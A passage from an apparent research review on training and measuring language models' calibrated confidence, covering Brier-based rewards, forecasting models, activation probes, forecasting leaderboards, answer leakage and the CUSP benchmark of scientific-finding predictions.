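where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer earns $2q - q^2$ and a wrong one loses $q^2$. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

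$$p\,(2q - q^2) - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2.$$

For an answer that is right 60% of the time, the average reward is $1.2q - q^2$, which is highest at $q = 0.6$. A model that reports 60% receives 0.36 on average, while one that reports 90% receives 0.27. The adjusted reward of Leng and colleagues is linear in the stated confidence, so it has no peak between 0% and 100%.

Honest reporting earns $p^2$ on average. This rises with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. That incentive to answer correctly depends on the scoring rule. With log loss in place of the Brier penalty, an honest 60% answer would earn 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn 0. The Brier penalty avoids this because it can never exceed 1, the bonus for a right answer.

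The reward calibrates only the model's stated confidence. A model that fully optimised the reward would give its best answer every time, so its sampled confidence (the share of samples that give that answer) would be 100% even when its stated confidence was correctly 60%. Ordinary rewards sharpen the distribution of answers in the same way. Stated confidence is therefore a better measure of how sure such a model is than sample counts, which would overstate it.

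Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model had to detect missing evidence. Then they tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The figures below are all for stated confidence, and those for discrimination are AUROC.

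| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other datasets, ECE | Other datasets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, confidence from a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

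The earlier finding that base models are well calibrated was about sampled confidence, so the base model's poor scores don't contradict it. After the model was trained on correctness alone, its stated confidence contained no information about which answers were right. Adding the Brier term fixed this but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

The most interesting result is in the last column, where AUROC rises from 0.54 to 0.68 on subjects outside the training set. This means the model got better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. A model could lower its ECE just by reporting lower confidence, for example 50% wherever it used to report 90%. But AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so lowering them all without changing their order would not affect it.

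The reward accounted for most of the improvement in calibration. When Damani and colleagues prompted the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its ECE on the other datasets fell only from 0.46 to 0.39. The Brier-trained model reached 0.26 even when they told it to skip the analysis.

Training on mathematics transferred less well. After training on 15,000 maths problems with the same reward, the model had an AUROC of 0.60 on five non-mathematical datasets. Its Brier score on them was 0.28, which is better than the base model's 0.46 but worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. A variant first trained to imitate written analyses of uncertainty had a Brier score of 0.24, but it was less accurate on those datasets than the base model. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error outside the training domain often remains high.

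### Questions made from the news

All of those questions had answers when the model was trained. Forecasting questions are closer to research questions, since the answer doesn't exist yet when the forecaster makes a prediction. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) turned news reports into about 52,000 forecasting questions and used them to train OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model.

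One language model wrote up to three questions for each of 248,321 articles. A typical question was who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. A second model removed questions that the article did not clearly answer and kept the best remaining one per article. Further filtering kept only questions about events since January 2024 with short, non-numeric answers, leaving 52,183 of the original 744,963.

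Answers to questions about past events can leak to the model. Over 40% of the selected questions gave away their own answers, so the second model rewrote those passages, and a text search removed any question that still contained its answer. OpenForecaster also reads background articles before it forecasts. Search engines can return pages that were edited after the event, so Chandak and colleagues took these articles from fixed monthly archives and used only those published at least a month before a question's resolution date. Training questions stopped at April 2025, when the starting model, Qwen3-8B, came out. The test questions ran from May to August and came from different news outlets.

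When Chandak and colleagues trained the model on 30,000 questions without this filtering, it became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question. *Curating the Future*, the paper's later conference version, also stresses that training on the raw questions lowers performance and that only the curated ones improve it.

Chandak and colleagues compared three rewards. Their "Brier score" is the reward $R$ from above, so higher is better, and a model that gave every answer 0% confidence would score 0. Rewarding accuracy alone produced scores below 0, worse than giving every answer 0% confidence. Rewarding $R$ alone improved both accuracy and calibration, but in about 40% of samples the model answered "Unknown" with near-zero confidence.

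This reluctance to guess follows from the formula. An honest guess with a 10% chance of being right earns only $0.1^2 = 0.01$ on average, hardly more than "Unknown". The third reward adds an extra point for a right answer, raising that guess's average reward to 0.11. Because the extra point doesn't depend on $q$, reporting $q$ honestly still maximizes the expected reward. With this reward the model said "Unknown" only about 4% of the time. It was also more accurate than with $R$ alone and had an equally good score.

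For the final model, OpenForecaster, Chandak and colleagues added 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. For the test set, they started with 1,000 new questions and removed those that a model with web search could not answer and those whose answers were public before the test period. They then checked the rest by hand, which left 302 questions. OpenForecaster answered 33% of them correctly. It had a better score than GPT-OSS-120B, an open model about fifteen times its size, and was more accurate than the even larger Qwen3-235B, though less accurate than some other models.

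Training OpenForecaster to predict future events also improved its calibration on three benchmarks of settled questions: SimpleQA (factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (mixed exam questions). It took these tests without any background articles. Calibration therefore transferred from questions whose answers nobody had at the time to questions whose answers people already have. A researcher with an open problem needs it to transfer to questions nobody has answered yet, which these benchmarks don't test.

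### Yes-or-no forecasts

A simpler kind of training asks the model only for the probability that a statement about the future is true. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 such questions, using the log score as the reward. The log score is safe here because the model doesn't choose an answer, so it can't raise its reward by deliberately choosing a wrong one.

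On 293 questions people had written for Metaculus, training improved the Brier score by 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179, and cut the ECE by about half, from 0.218 to 0.104. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model barely improved its Brier score and made its ECE slightly worse. Turtel and colleagues work at Lightning Rod Labs, a company that generates training data of this kind, but the Metaculus questions are independent of their method. The researchers report no measure of discrimination, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better judgement about which events would happen and how much from less extreme probabilities.

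The earlier *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used the Brier score as a reward on questions from Polymarket, where people bet money on events. The best system combined seven forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter model. It lowered the Brier score on 1,265 test questions from 0.215 to 0.190 and the ECE from 0.089 to 0.062. Market prices were still clearly better, with a Brier score of 0.151 and an ECE of 0.043.

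That project also showed that a training algorithm can remove the incentive for honest forecasts that a proper scoring rule creates. GRPO, a common algorithm for reward training, samples several forecasts for the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In its standard form, it also divides each difference from the average by the spread of scores in the group. Suppose that an event of some type happens 90% of the time, and that the model sometimes forecasts 90% and sometimes 100%. When the event happens, the 100% forecast scores better by 0.01. When it doesn't, the 90% forecast scores better by 0.19. The 90% forecast scores better on average, since $0.1 \times 0.19$ is more than $0.9 \times 0.01$. But dividing by the spread removes the difference in size between these two margins, so training favors the 100% forecast, which scores better nine times out of ten.

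Turtel and colleagues saw this drift in practice. With the standard algorithm, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, only 7.9% were in those tenths. Chandak and colleagues also left out the division.

### Better judgement or lower numbers

Has a model trained like this learned to recognise its mistakes, or has it only learned to say smaller numbers? The average reward gives a partial answer. Since $R$ is correctness minus the Brier penalty, the decomposition of the Brier score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty gives

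$$\text{average reward} = b^2 + R_{\text{resolution}} - R_{\text{reliability}},$$

where $b$ is the share of right answers. A model with calibrated but uninformative confidence would say $b$ every time and earn exactly $b^2$.

In one of Chandak and colleagues' smaller training runs, accuracy on validation questions rose from 19.3% to 22.4% and the average reward rose from −0.009 to 0.086. If the model had stated its overall accuracy $b$ as its confidence every time, its average reward would have been $b^2$, which is 0.037 before training and 0.050 after. The model did worse than this before training and better afterwards, so by the end its confidence must have been informative, with a resolution of at least 0.036. But the untrained model's confidence may also have been informative, with overconfidence cancelling out the benefit, so these figures don't show that training taught the model anything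 about which answers to doubt.

Calibration can improve while discrimination gets worse. Chandak and colleagues trained one variant to imitate another model's forecasting before the reward training began. It was more accurate than the version without this stage and almost perfectly calibrated, but its average reward was slightly lower. The formula implies that its confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A developer who compared only calibration curves would have chosen the less informative forecaster.

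Individual forecasts show both kinds of learning. One question asked which country would face a new 25% US tariff by the end of July 2025. Before training, the model predicted South Korea with 85% confidence. After 400 training steps it gave the same answer with 60% confidence, and after 800 it predicted China with 30%. The right answer was India, so the model had learned to be less confident but still got the answer wrong. On a question about which official would give Harvard a week to produce records, the model went from naming the wrong official with 95% confidence to naming the right one with 70%.

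Before these forecasting models existed, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models to predict whether a given answer was right, in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. They found that about a thousand graded answers were enough to beat methods without such training, and that the resulting estimates carried over to new types of question. A penalty that kept the fine-tuned model close to the original improved calibration with almost no change in discrimination. It cut the average ECE from 29.9% to 10.8%, while the AUROC rose only from 70.2% to 71.6%.

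They also found that a capable model could learn to judge another model's answers without access to that model's internals. Kadavath and colleagues had linked good confidence estimates to self-knowledge, but this result suggests that much of the skill is ordinary judgement about questions and answers. This matters for open problems because a model that could sense its own ignorance directly might do so on any subject, whereas one that judges answers on their merits needs to know something about the subject.

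### What internal activations add

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to predict whether a forecast would turn out right. They mainly studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B. Like OpenForecaster, it starts from Qwen3-8B, and it was trained on the same set of news questions. They also tested two GLM models without training them further.

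| Model | Stated confidence, ECE | Probe, ECE | Stated confidence, AUROC | Probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

Eternis-Forecaster was still overconfident after training. When it stated about 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated about 75%, it was right 44% of the time. The probe corrected most of this overconfidence, but it was no better than the stated confidence at telling right forecasts from wrong ones. So on these questions, the activations held little usable information about correctness that the stated confidence lacked, and a simple correction fitted to past forecasts might have worked about as well as the probe.

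The probes did improve on the GLM models' stated confidence, in both calibration and discrimination. For GLM-4.7-Flash, though, the advantage in discrimination could be due to chance once Sarfati and colleagues excluded runs whose reasoning already revealed the answer. One explanation is that outcome training teaches a model to state what its activations already indicate, which would leave a probe little to add. The comparison is only suggestive, because the forecaster and the GLM models differ in much more than their training on outcomes.

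Sarfati and colleagues also tested the forecaster on questions based on Al Jazeera articles, from the public release of Chandak and colleagues' dataset. Transfer was poor. The AUROC of the forecaster's stated confidence fell from 0.758 to 0.587, not far from guessing, and the probe's ECE rose from 0.044 to 0.140. These were still short questions about world news, much closer to the training questions than anything in alignment research. The probe did much better on a set of sports questions, with an ECE of 0.064.

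In the same study, the forecaster was correct 86% to 94% of the time when the background articles mentioned the right answer, and only 26% to 33% of the time otherwise. This may help explain its discrimination, since a model could tell many of its right answers from its wrong ones by checking whether the articles point to an obvious candidate. The forecaster's reasoning seems to matter less. Sarfati and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter version answer with and without reasoning, and the two sets of confidences had a rank correlation of 0.90. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

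If confidence depends mostly on cues like this, it may be of little use on an open research question. For example, a search for articles on whether an agent would keep accepting correction after reflecting on its goals would find many people asserting one answer or the other. A model that has learned to trust answers that appear in the articles could become confident in one merely because someone asserted it.

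### Questions that nobody scores

Transfer can fail even when the subject stays the same and only the format changes. Chandak and colleagues compared training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions with training on 20,000 questions whose answer is a name or a place. Training on yes-or-no questions raised the score on name-or-place questions only from −0.009 to 0.004, while training on name-or-place questions raised it to 0.086. Training only on name-or-place questions did not improve yes-or-no forecasts on Metaculus. They got the best overall results by mixing the two types, which requires scored examples of both.

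Researchers also exclude the questions that matter most here when they build these datasets. Chandak and colleagues' filter rejected 60% of the candidate questions, most often because the article did not settle them. *Future-as-Label* likewise drops any question whose outcome its resolver cannot establish with high confidence. This is sensible, since a wrong answer key would reward the model for wrong predictions. But the reward and the test scores, like the loss in pretraining, therefore never depend on a claim that remains unresolved.

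There is still reason to expect some transfer. Damani and colleagues' model learned from questions with missing paragraphs, and its confidence became more informative on trivia, science and mathematics. It may have learned a general habit of checking whether the evidence supports the answer. On an open question, that habit would at least make the model less likely to give 95% confidence to an answer based on a weak argument. But recognizing that evidence is missing isn't enough to determine whether the confidence should be 30% or 70%. In the experiments, the model learned which numbers to use from the scored answers.

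Researchers could test this more directly by training a model only on questions that were settled within weeks and scoring it on questions that took years to settle. This would show whether the model stays calibrated on harder and slower questions, though it would still leave out questions that are never settled. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists calibration under changed conditions among the things that future work needs.

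Some checks on a model's confidence don't require knowing the correct answer. For example, its confidences in mutually exclusive answers should add up to no more than 100%. Damani and colleagues sampled different answers to the same question and added up the confidences. For their Brier-trained model, the totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded 100% on other datasets, though by less than after ordinary reward training.

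Chandak and colleagues ran ten consistency checks on questions about events as late as 2028. The main text of their paper reports that training reduced inconsistency by 44% on one measure and 19% on another, but their detailed results show average improvements of only 15% and 4%. After training, the forecasts for "A and B" were much more consistent with those for A and for B. On the simplest check, whether the probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to 100%, the trained model was worse than the original by 46% on the first measure and 37% on the second. A model that had learned to give low probabilities in general would fail this check, for example by giving 30% to both a statement and its opposite. However, the measures record only the size of the mismatch, so the two probabilities may instead have added up to more than 100%.

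## Forecasts of events and scientific results after the training cutoff

A model cannot have memorized the outcome of an event that happened after its training text ends. If it gives the event a probability, we can score that probability once the outcome is known. Such forecasts are the best scorable substitute for open research questions.

The test is fair only if no news of the outcome reaches the model. Xu and colleagues distinguish parametric leakage, where the training text contained the outcome, from feature leakage, where the background material given to the model dates from after the forecast. Asking about future events rules out both, but researchers must wait for the outcomes, so many ask about past events instead and try to hide what happened.

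*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) includes a simple check for parametric leakage. It asks GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and eight other models 287 questions as if on 1 July 2026, although most of the models came out after that date. Without a search tool, the best of them scored 55.0 on the Brier Index, a scale on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50. Published scores fit the formula

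$$\text{Brier Index} = 100\,\bigl(1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier score}}\bigr),$$

so 55.0 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.20, against 0.25 for always answering 50%. A model that remembered the outcomes would have done far better. The low score also means that even very capable models knew little about these events until they could read the news.

### World events

The best-known ongoing test is ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute. According to Epoch AI, half of its questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and half are generated from databases, such as economic statistics. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests. In an earlier update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute reported that superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points and that it expected parity in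 November 2026. Parity probably came sooner, according to its July 2026 report, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for each question's difficulty.

Contests show the same trend. When Metaculus (2026) launched its FutureEval benchmark in February, people were still ahead, and Metaculus projected that AI systems would pass its professional forecasters in mid-2027. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times) reports that an AI system won the site's seasonal cup for the first time on 5 September, and that others came second and fifth. The best of these systems combine several language models and give them extra data, so their results don't transfer directly to a chatbot that answers a question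 on its own.

All of this concerns accuracy, and forecasters can be equally accurate without being equally well calibrated. Suppose that half the events in a set happen, so the uncertainty term of the Brier score is 0.25. A calibrated forecaster with a resolution of 0.10 scores 0.15. A second forecaster with a resolution of 0.13 and a miscalibration penalty of 0.03 also scores 0.15, so the two tie on a leaderboard of Brier scores. The second forecaster knows more, but her probabilities are typically off by about 17 percentage points.

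Entrants also receive the current market price with each market question, so one that copies the price will be about as calibrated as the market, regardless of how well it understands the event. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench as of 11 August. Of those with enough settled market questions, 442 scored worse than the price they had received, and none beat it after a correction for the number of forecasters tested. Good calibration on these questions is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do without a price, and there is no market price for questions such as whether an agent would keep accepting correction after reflecting on its goals.

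Separate measurements of calibration are harder to find than accuracy scores. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) scores calibration separately from two other abilities, using four models' forecasts of all 104 matches. The models differed little in accuracy, but their returns from betting at real odds ranged from −18% to +10%. When they reviewed their wrong picks, one model acknowledged the error in 36% of cases and another in 86%. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company reports that AI agents are sometimes too confident in their reasoning, though he says people are too.

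A poor score can also have a cause other than miscalibration. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, split a forecaster's average shortfall into an information gap and a reporting gap. Take a group of questions for which the articles a model found support a probability of 60%. Everything published by that date would have supported 80% for half of these questions and 40% for the other half. With the Brier score, the information gap is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. If the model reports 90% on all of them, it adds a reporting gap of $(0.9 - 0.6)^2 = 0.09$. The total is 0.13, which is also what we get by comparing 90% directly with the 80% and the 40%:

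$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9-0.8)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9-0.4)^2 = 0.13.$$

Only the reporting gap is a failure of calibration. A model that searches badly but reports 60% would be perfectly calibrated and merely uninformed.

Ye and colleagues tested GLM-4.5-Air, a model released in July 2025, on events from March to May 2026. On one set of questions with two or more possible outcomes, its Brier score was 0.731. This version of the score adds up the squared errors for all the outcomes, so the worst possible score is 2. Giving every outcome equal probability would have scored 0.771, so the model's searches and reasoning helped it little. Training on the outcomes of earlier events lowered the score to 0.626. The researchers swapped evidence between the trained and untrained versions and found that the gain came from both better searching and better reporting.

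The questions that guide research are usually conditional. Someone planning an experiment, for example, wants to know what will happen if she uses one training method instead of another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts interviewed for the article expect gradual improvement, and the institute is preparing a new test. Until that test is done, the contest results are weak evidence of how well AI systems answer conditional questions.

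### Leaked answers and skewed question sets

When researchers ask a model about past events, a search tool can easily give the answer away. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, mentions search results with wrong dates and confusion about when a model's training text ended. In one of the analyses, an AI system had a Brier score of 0.108 on two settled rounds of ForecastBench, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results. If leaks were spread evenly, an agent that reads 50 results per question would meet at least one on about 56% of questions. Not every leak reveals the answer, but learning the answers to just 3% of the questions this way would account for the system's whole lead. The system's test on events that had not yet happened had only 64 questions, which its developers considered too few to distinguish its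 performance from the market's.

Leaving out unsettled questions can skew a test set even if nothing leaks. For example, a calibrated forecaster might give 20% to each of 1,000 questions of the form "Will this happen by the end of 2030?" By October 2026, 50 of the events have happened, but none of the others can count as a "no" until the deadline passes. A researcher who collects the settled questions then gets 50 questions, all answered yes, and the calibrated forecaster appears to be 80 points too low. Using only questions whose deadlines have passed avoids this error.

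A milder problem can affect live leaderboards, where some questions settle sooner than others. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out that four Google DeepMind models beat the superforecaster median on the preliminary board in March 2026, but only one still did in April, after more questions had settled. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' own company, so it has an interest in the comparison, and the piece predates the institute's July report. Its warning about early results is still reasonable.

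A correction fitted afterwards also accounts for part of some AI systems' scores. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that beat the human crowd only after Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to past forecasts and outcomes and uses it to adjust new forecasts. Nobody had applied the same correction to the crowd's forecasts. The correction is legitimate if the goal is good probabilities of world events. But fitting the curve requires scored forecasts on similar questions, so it can't help with questions that never get scored.

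### Scientific findings

World events are rather different from research questions. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents CUSP, one large test on science, built from 4,760 findings published between January 2024 and March 2026. Most come from the journals *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and the rest are widely read AI papers and records from AI leaderboards. GPT-4o turned the abstracts into questions, and Grok-3 removed those that were vague or didn't match the source, leaving 17,429 questions of four types.

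One of the findings in CUSP concerned drugs that act on the same receptor as morphine. CUSP's first question was whether anyone would show, by December 2025, that a certain class of these drugs enhances pain relief in mice without worsening the side effects on breathing and the heart. The other questions were which of four approaches was most likely to achieve this, when the result would appear, and how the model would obtain it. The result appeared in December 2025, but GPT-5.4 answered that it would not appear by then, chose the wrong approach, and predicted a date of November 2029.

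The questions about whether a finding will appear include 2,755 real findings and 3,656 altered ones. GPT-4o made the altered findings by changing a detail, such as a threshold or a condition, so that the abstract no longer supported the claim. The right answer is "yes" for the real findings and "no" for the altered ones. Wu and colleagues average the accuracy on the two types so that a model can't do well by always giving the same answer.

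The six models also stated their confidence. The figures below come from the paper's detailed results. They appear to combine findings from before and after each model's cutoff, because the accuracies fall between those for the two periods.

| Model | Mechanism: confidence | Mechanism: accuracy | Mechanism: ECE | Will it appear: confidence | Will it appear: accuracy | Will it appear: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
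| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 82% | 0.031 | 70% | 50% | 0.204 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 72% | 0.014 | 71% | 51% | 0.216 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 91% | 59% | 0.316 | 56% | 48% | 0.247 |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 53% | 0.346 | 73% | 52% | 0.213 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84% | 47% | 0.369 | 71% | 52% | 0.232 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 43% | 0.391 | 76% | 45% | 0.309 |

The paper's main text gives slightly different values: 0.033 for GPT-5.4 and 0.022 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on mechanisms, and a range of 0.16 to 0.31 on whether a finding will appear. GPT-5.4 chose the right mechanism for 79.2% of the findings from after its training cutoff, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

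The mechanism results are encouraging for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose stated confidence was close to their accuracy on questions at the edge of published science. The other four models were overconfident by 32 to 39 points, so not all post-trained models have this kind of calibration. It also depended on the models being given four options that included the right answer, which an open research problem doesn't provide. When GPT-5.4 had to propose a method itself, the grader (another language model) gave it only 3.3 out of 10 for matching the approach that had worked, and the other models scored lower.

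The models could hardly tell real findings from altered ones when asked whether a finding would appear. GPT-5.4 said "yes" to 63.5% of the real findings and 60.3% of the altered ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 26.6% and 30.0%, and Llama 3.3 to 93.2% and 90.8%. Each model favored one answer and gave it about equally often for real and altered findings. A calibrated forecaster that did no better would have stated a confidence only slightly above 50%, but five of the six models stated an average confidence of 70% or more.

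### Before and after the cutoff

CUSP covers findings from before and after each model's cutoff, so it can directly test whether models are overconfident because the training text lacks the answer. If that is the reason, they should be much better calibrated on the earlier findings. Wu and colleagues compared three models on 500 of the findings. The table gives their results without web search.

| Model and cutoff | Mechanism ECE, before | Mechanism ECE, after | Overconfidence about appearance, before | Overconfidence about appearance, after |
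|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (August 2025) | 0.040 | 0.041 | 20 points | 14 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (January 2025) | 0.074 | 0.040 | 23 points | 16 points |
| DeepSeek R1 (July 2024) | 0.252 | 0.332 | 9 points | 9 points |

The last two columns average the gap between confidence and accuracy over real and altered findings, weighting each type equally. The paper reports the two types separately, but those figures are easy to misread. Sorting questions by their outcome makes even a perfectly calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated, so the two types have to be combined. For example, if 70% of a set of claims are true, a forecaster who gives each claim 70% is perfectly calibrated. But on the true claims alone she is right every time and seems underconfident by 30 points, and on the false claims alone she seems overconfident by 70.

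Calibration was about the same before and after the cutoff. DeepSeek R1 got worse most clearly, on mechanisms, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the later findings in both respects. The samples are small (only 123 of the 500 findings postdate GPT-5.4's cutoff), so differences of a few points could be chance, but there is no sign of a sharp drop at the cutoff. The models were about as overconfident on findings that were public before their cutoff, so the absence of an answer from the training text can't by itself explain their overconfidence.

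The models seem not to have learned the earlier findings either, so similar calibration before and after the cutoff doesn't show that learning the answer makes no difference. GPT-5.4's accuracy at predicting whether a finding would appear was about 50% before its cutoff and 49% after it. A paper published before the cutoff may be missing from the training text, or the model may have been trained on it once and retained nothing. For most of these questions, then, the model lacked the answer on both sides of the cutoff. Similar calibration in both cases fits the view that calibration depends on what a model has learned, and that the date itself matters little.

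The runs with web search come closer to testing what happens when the answer is available, because models with unrestricted search could find the published paper. For findings after the cutoff, unrestricted search raised accuracy in judging whether they would appear from 57% to 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 48% to 58% for DeepSeek R1, and from 53% to 55% for GPT-5.4. Search limited to material from before the cutoff changed each model's accuracy by at most four points, and it lowered GPT-5.4's.

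A model that can look up the result can still do badly if it overlooks an altered detail. One altered question in the paper asks whether a study will show that interactions between metals dominate a certain effect in catalysts "for particle sizes below 2 nm". GPT-5.4 found the real study, which reports the effect without that size limit, and answered "yes". On altered findings after its cutoff, unrestricted search increased its overconfidence from 21 to 51 points. The questions about appearance therefore partly measure how carefully a model checks each detail of a claim, so a low score on them is weaker evidence of poor scientific foresight than the paper's title suggests.

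### What counts as a failed prediction

Another weakness is that the altered findings could be true. GPT-4o made each one by changing a true claim, and the checking procedure required only that the source abstract no longer support it. The catalyst claim gets the answer "no" because its source abstract doesn't mention particles below 2 nm, but another laboratory could have shown it to be true by the deadline.

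Wrong labels of this kind probably don't explain the overconfidence. Suppose half of the altered findings were true, surely an overestimate, and GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to these as often as to the rest. Its average accuracy would rise from about 52% to 57%, still 13 points below its stated confidence of 70%.

A more serious problem for our purposes is that the set contains hardly any real failures, because failed experiments rarely appear in *Nature*. A researcher who asks a model whether her experiment will succeed wants to know how often attempts like hers fail, and altered versions of successful experiments can't measure that. The leaderboard questions are better because they include real failures. One was whether any AI system would reach 90% on a named coding test by June 2025, and the answer was no because none had.

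Wu and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with people on 100 AI-related findings, giving both the same background material. People correctly predicted whether a finding would appear 73.0% of the time, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, and chose the right mechanism 67.0% of the time, compared with 40.0%. This suggests that GPT-4o failed to use helpful information in the material. But many of the findings had come out before the participants answered. Although they were told to skip any they recognised, half-remembered results may still have helped them. GPT-4o was also the weakest choice for a comparison with current systems, because its training text ends in October 2023. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 82% of all the AI-related mechanism questions in CUSP, so people might not beat it at choosing mechanisms.

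None of the six models is among the strongest available now, and forecasts of scientific results may have improved since early 2026, as forecasts of world events have. The paper is also inconsistent about the lowest accuracy at predicting whether a finding will appear, giving 43.5% in the text and 45.3% in the tables, though both figures are below chance.

### Predicting experiments in particular fields

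For a researcher choosing between alignment experiments, the results in AI matter more than the average over all sciences, and the models did no better in AI than on average. Across the six models, mean accuracy on whether a finding would appear was 50% in AI and 52% in neuroscience. They chose the right mechanism 54% of the time in AI and 66% in neuroscience. CUSP has no separate category for the social sciences. Wu and colleagues break down accuracy by field but not calibration, so we can't tell whether a stated 80% is more reliable in neuroscience than in AI.

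Accuracy varied more across narrower topics. Average accuracy in predicting whether a result would appear was 64% on about 59 questions about AI benchmarks, and 35% on about ten questions about policy gradient methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms. The benchmark figure is plausible because benchmark scores tend to rise fairly steadily, and a model can extend the trend. But the paper lists only the most and least predictable topics in each field, and with many small samples, the extremes would differ widely even if all the topics were equally hard. If the benchmark result holds up, the question from the start of this report about a training method's effect on a sycophancy benchmark may be one of the easier kinds to forecast.

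The models also predicted dates that were too late. Their median error ranged from 4 months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o, and many of their predictions clustered on a few dates. Wu and colleagues note that always predicting the average date of the post-cutoff findings would have scored much better than any model. That comparison is rather unfair, because nobody could have known the average date in advance, and for GPT-5.4 all the eligible findings fell within a few months of each other.

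### Questions that had no outcome when the models answered

A separate part of CUSP, the Time Capsule, avoids leaks altogether because its questions were about things that hadn't happened by April 2026, such as global carbon dioxide emissions in 2027 and the best scores AI systems would reach on several benchmarks. Wu and colleagues couldn't use it to measure accuracy, so they looked at how much the models agreed with each other.

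One question has since been settled. The best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of AI agents that operate a computer, was 79.6% in April, and the models had to predict when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.4% in May. All six models had predicted a later date, consistent with their errors on the older findings.

Other forecasts are only now reaching their resolution dates. For October 2026, the models predicted that the best score without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, would rise from 56.8% to between 59% and 68%. On the science test GPQA Diamond, they all predicted a score between 95.2% and 96.5%. This agreement isn't strong evidence that they are right, since the models had the same starting score and were trained on much of the same text.

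Some forecasting errors can be found before any outcome is known. DeepSeek R1 predicted a best score on Humanity's Last Exam of 64% for April 2027 and 62% for October 2027. GPT-OSS-20B predicted that the best score with tools would be 75% in October 2026 and 73% six months later. A record can't go down, so at least one forecast in each pair is wrong. The models presumably treated each date as a separate question. As with Chandak and colleagues' consistency checks, a model can pass this check even if all its forecasts are wrong.

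### Models trained only on old text

Forecasting tests mostly score questions that are settled within months, because researchers can't wait thirty years for an outcome. The earlier argument about which claims get settled gives some reason to think that questions that take decades to settle are different. Researchers could test a model on such questions if its training text ended a century ago, because many of the outcomes are now known.

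Several such models exist. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on English text from 1700 to 1913, mostly books from Harvard's library. Talkie-1930 has 13 billion parameters and a cutoff at the end of 1930. An experimenter could ask TypewriterLM whether the lines some astronomers saw on Mars were real canals, or whether the Earth is more than a billion years old. Writers in 1913 disagreed about both questions, which later evidence has settled.

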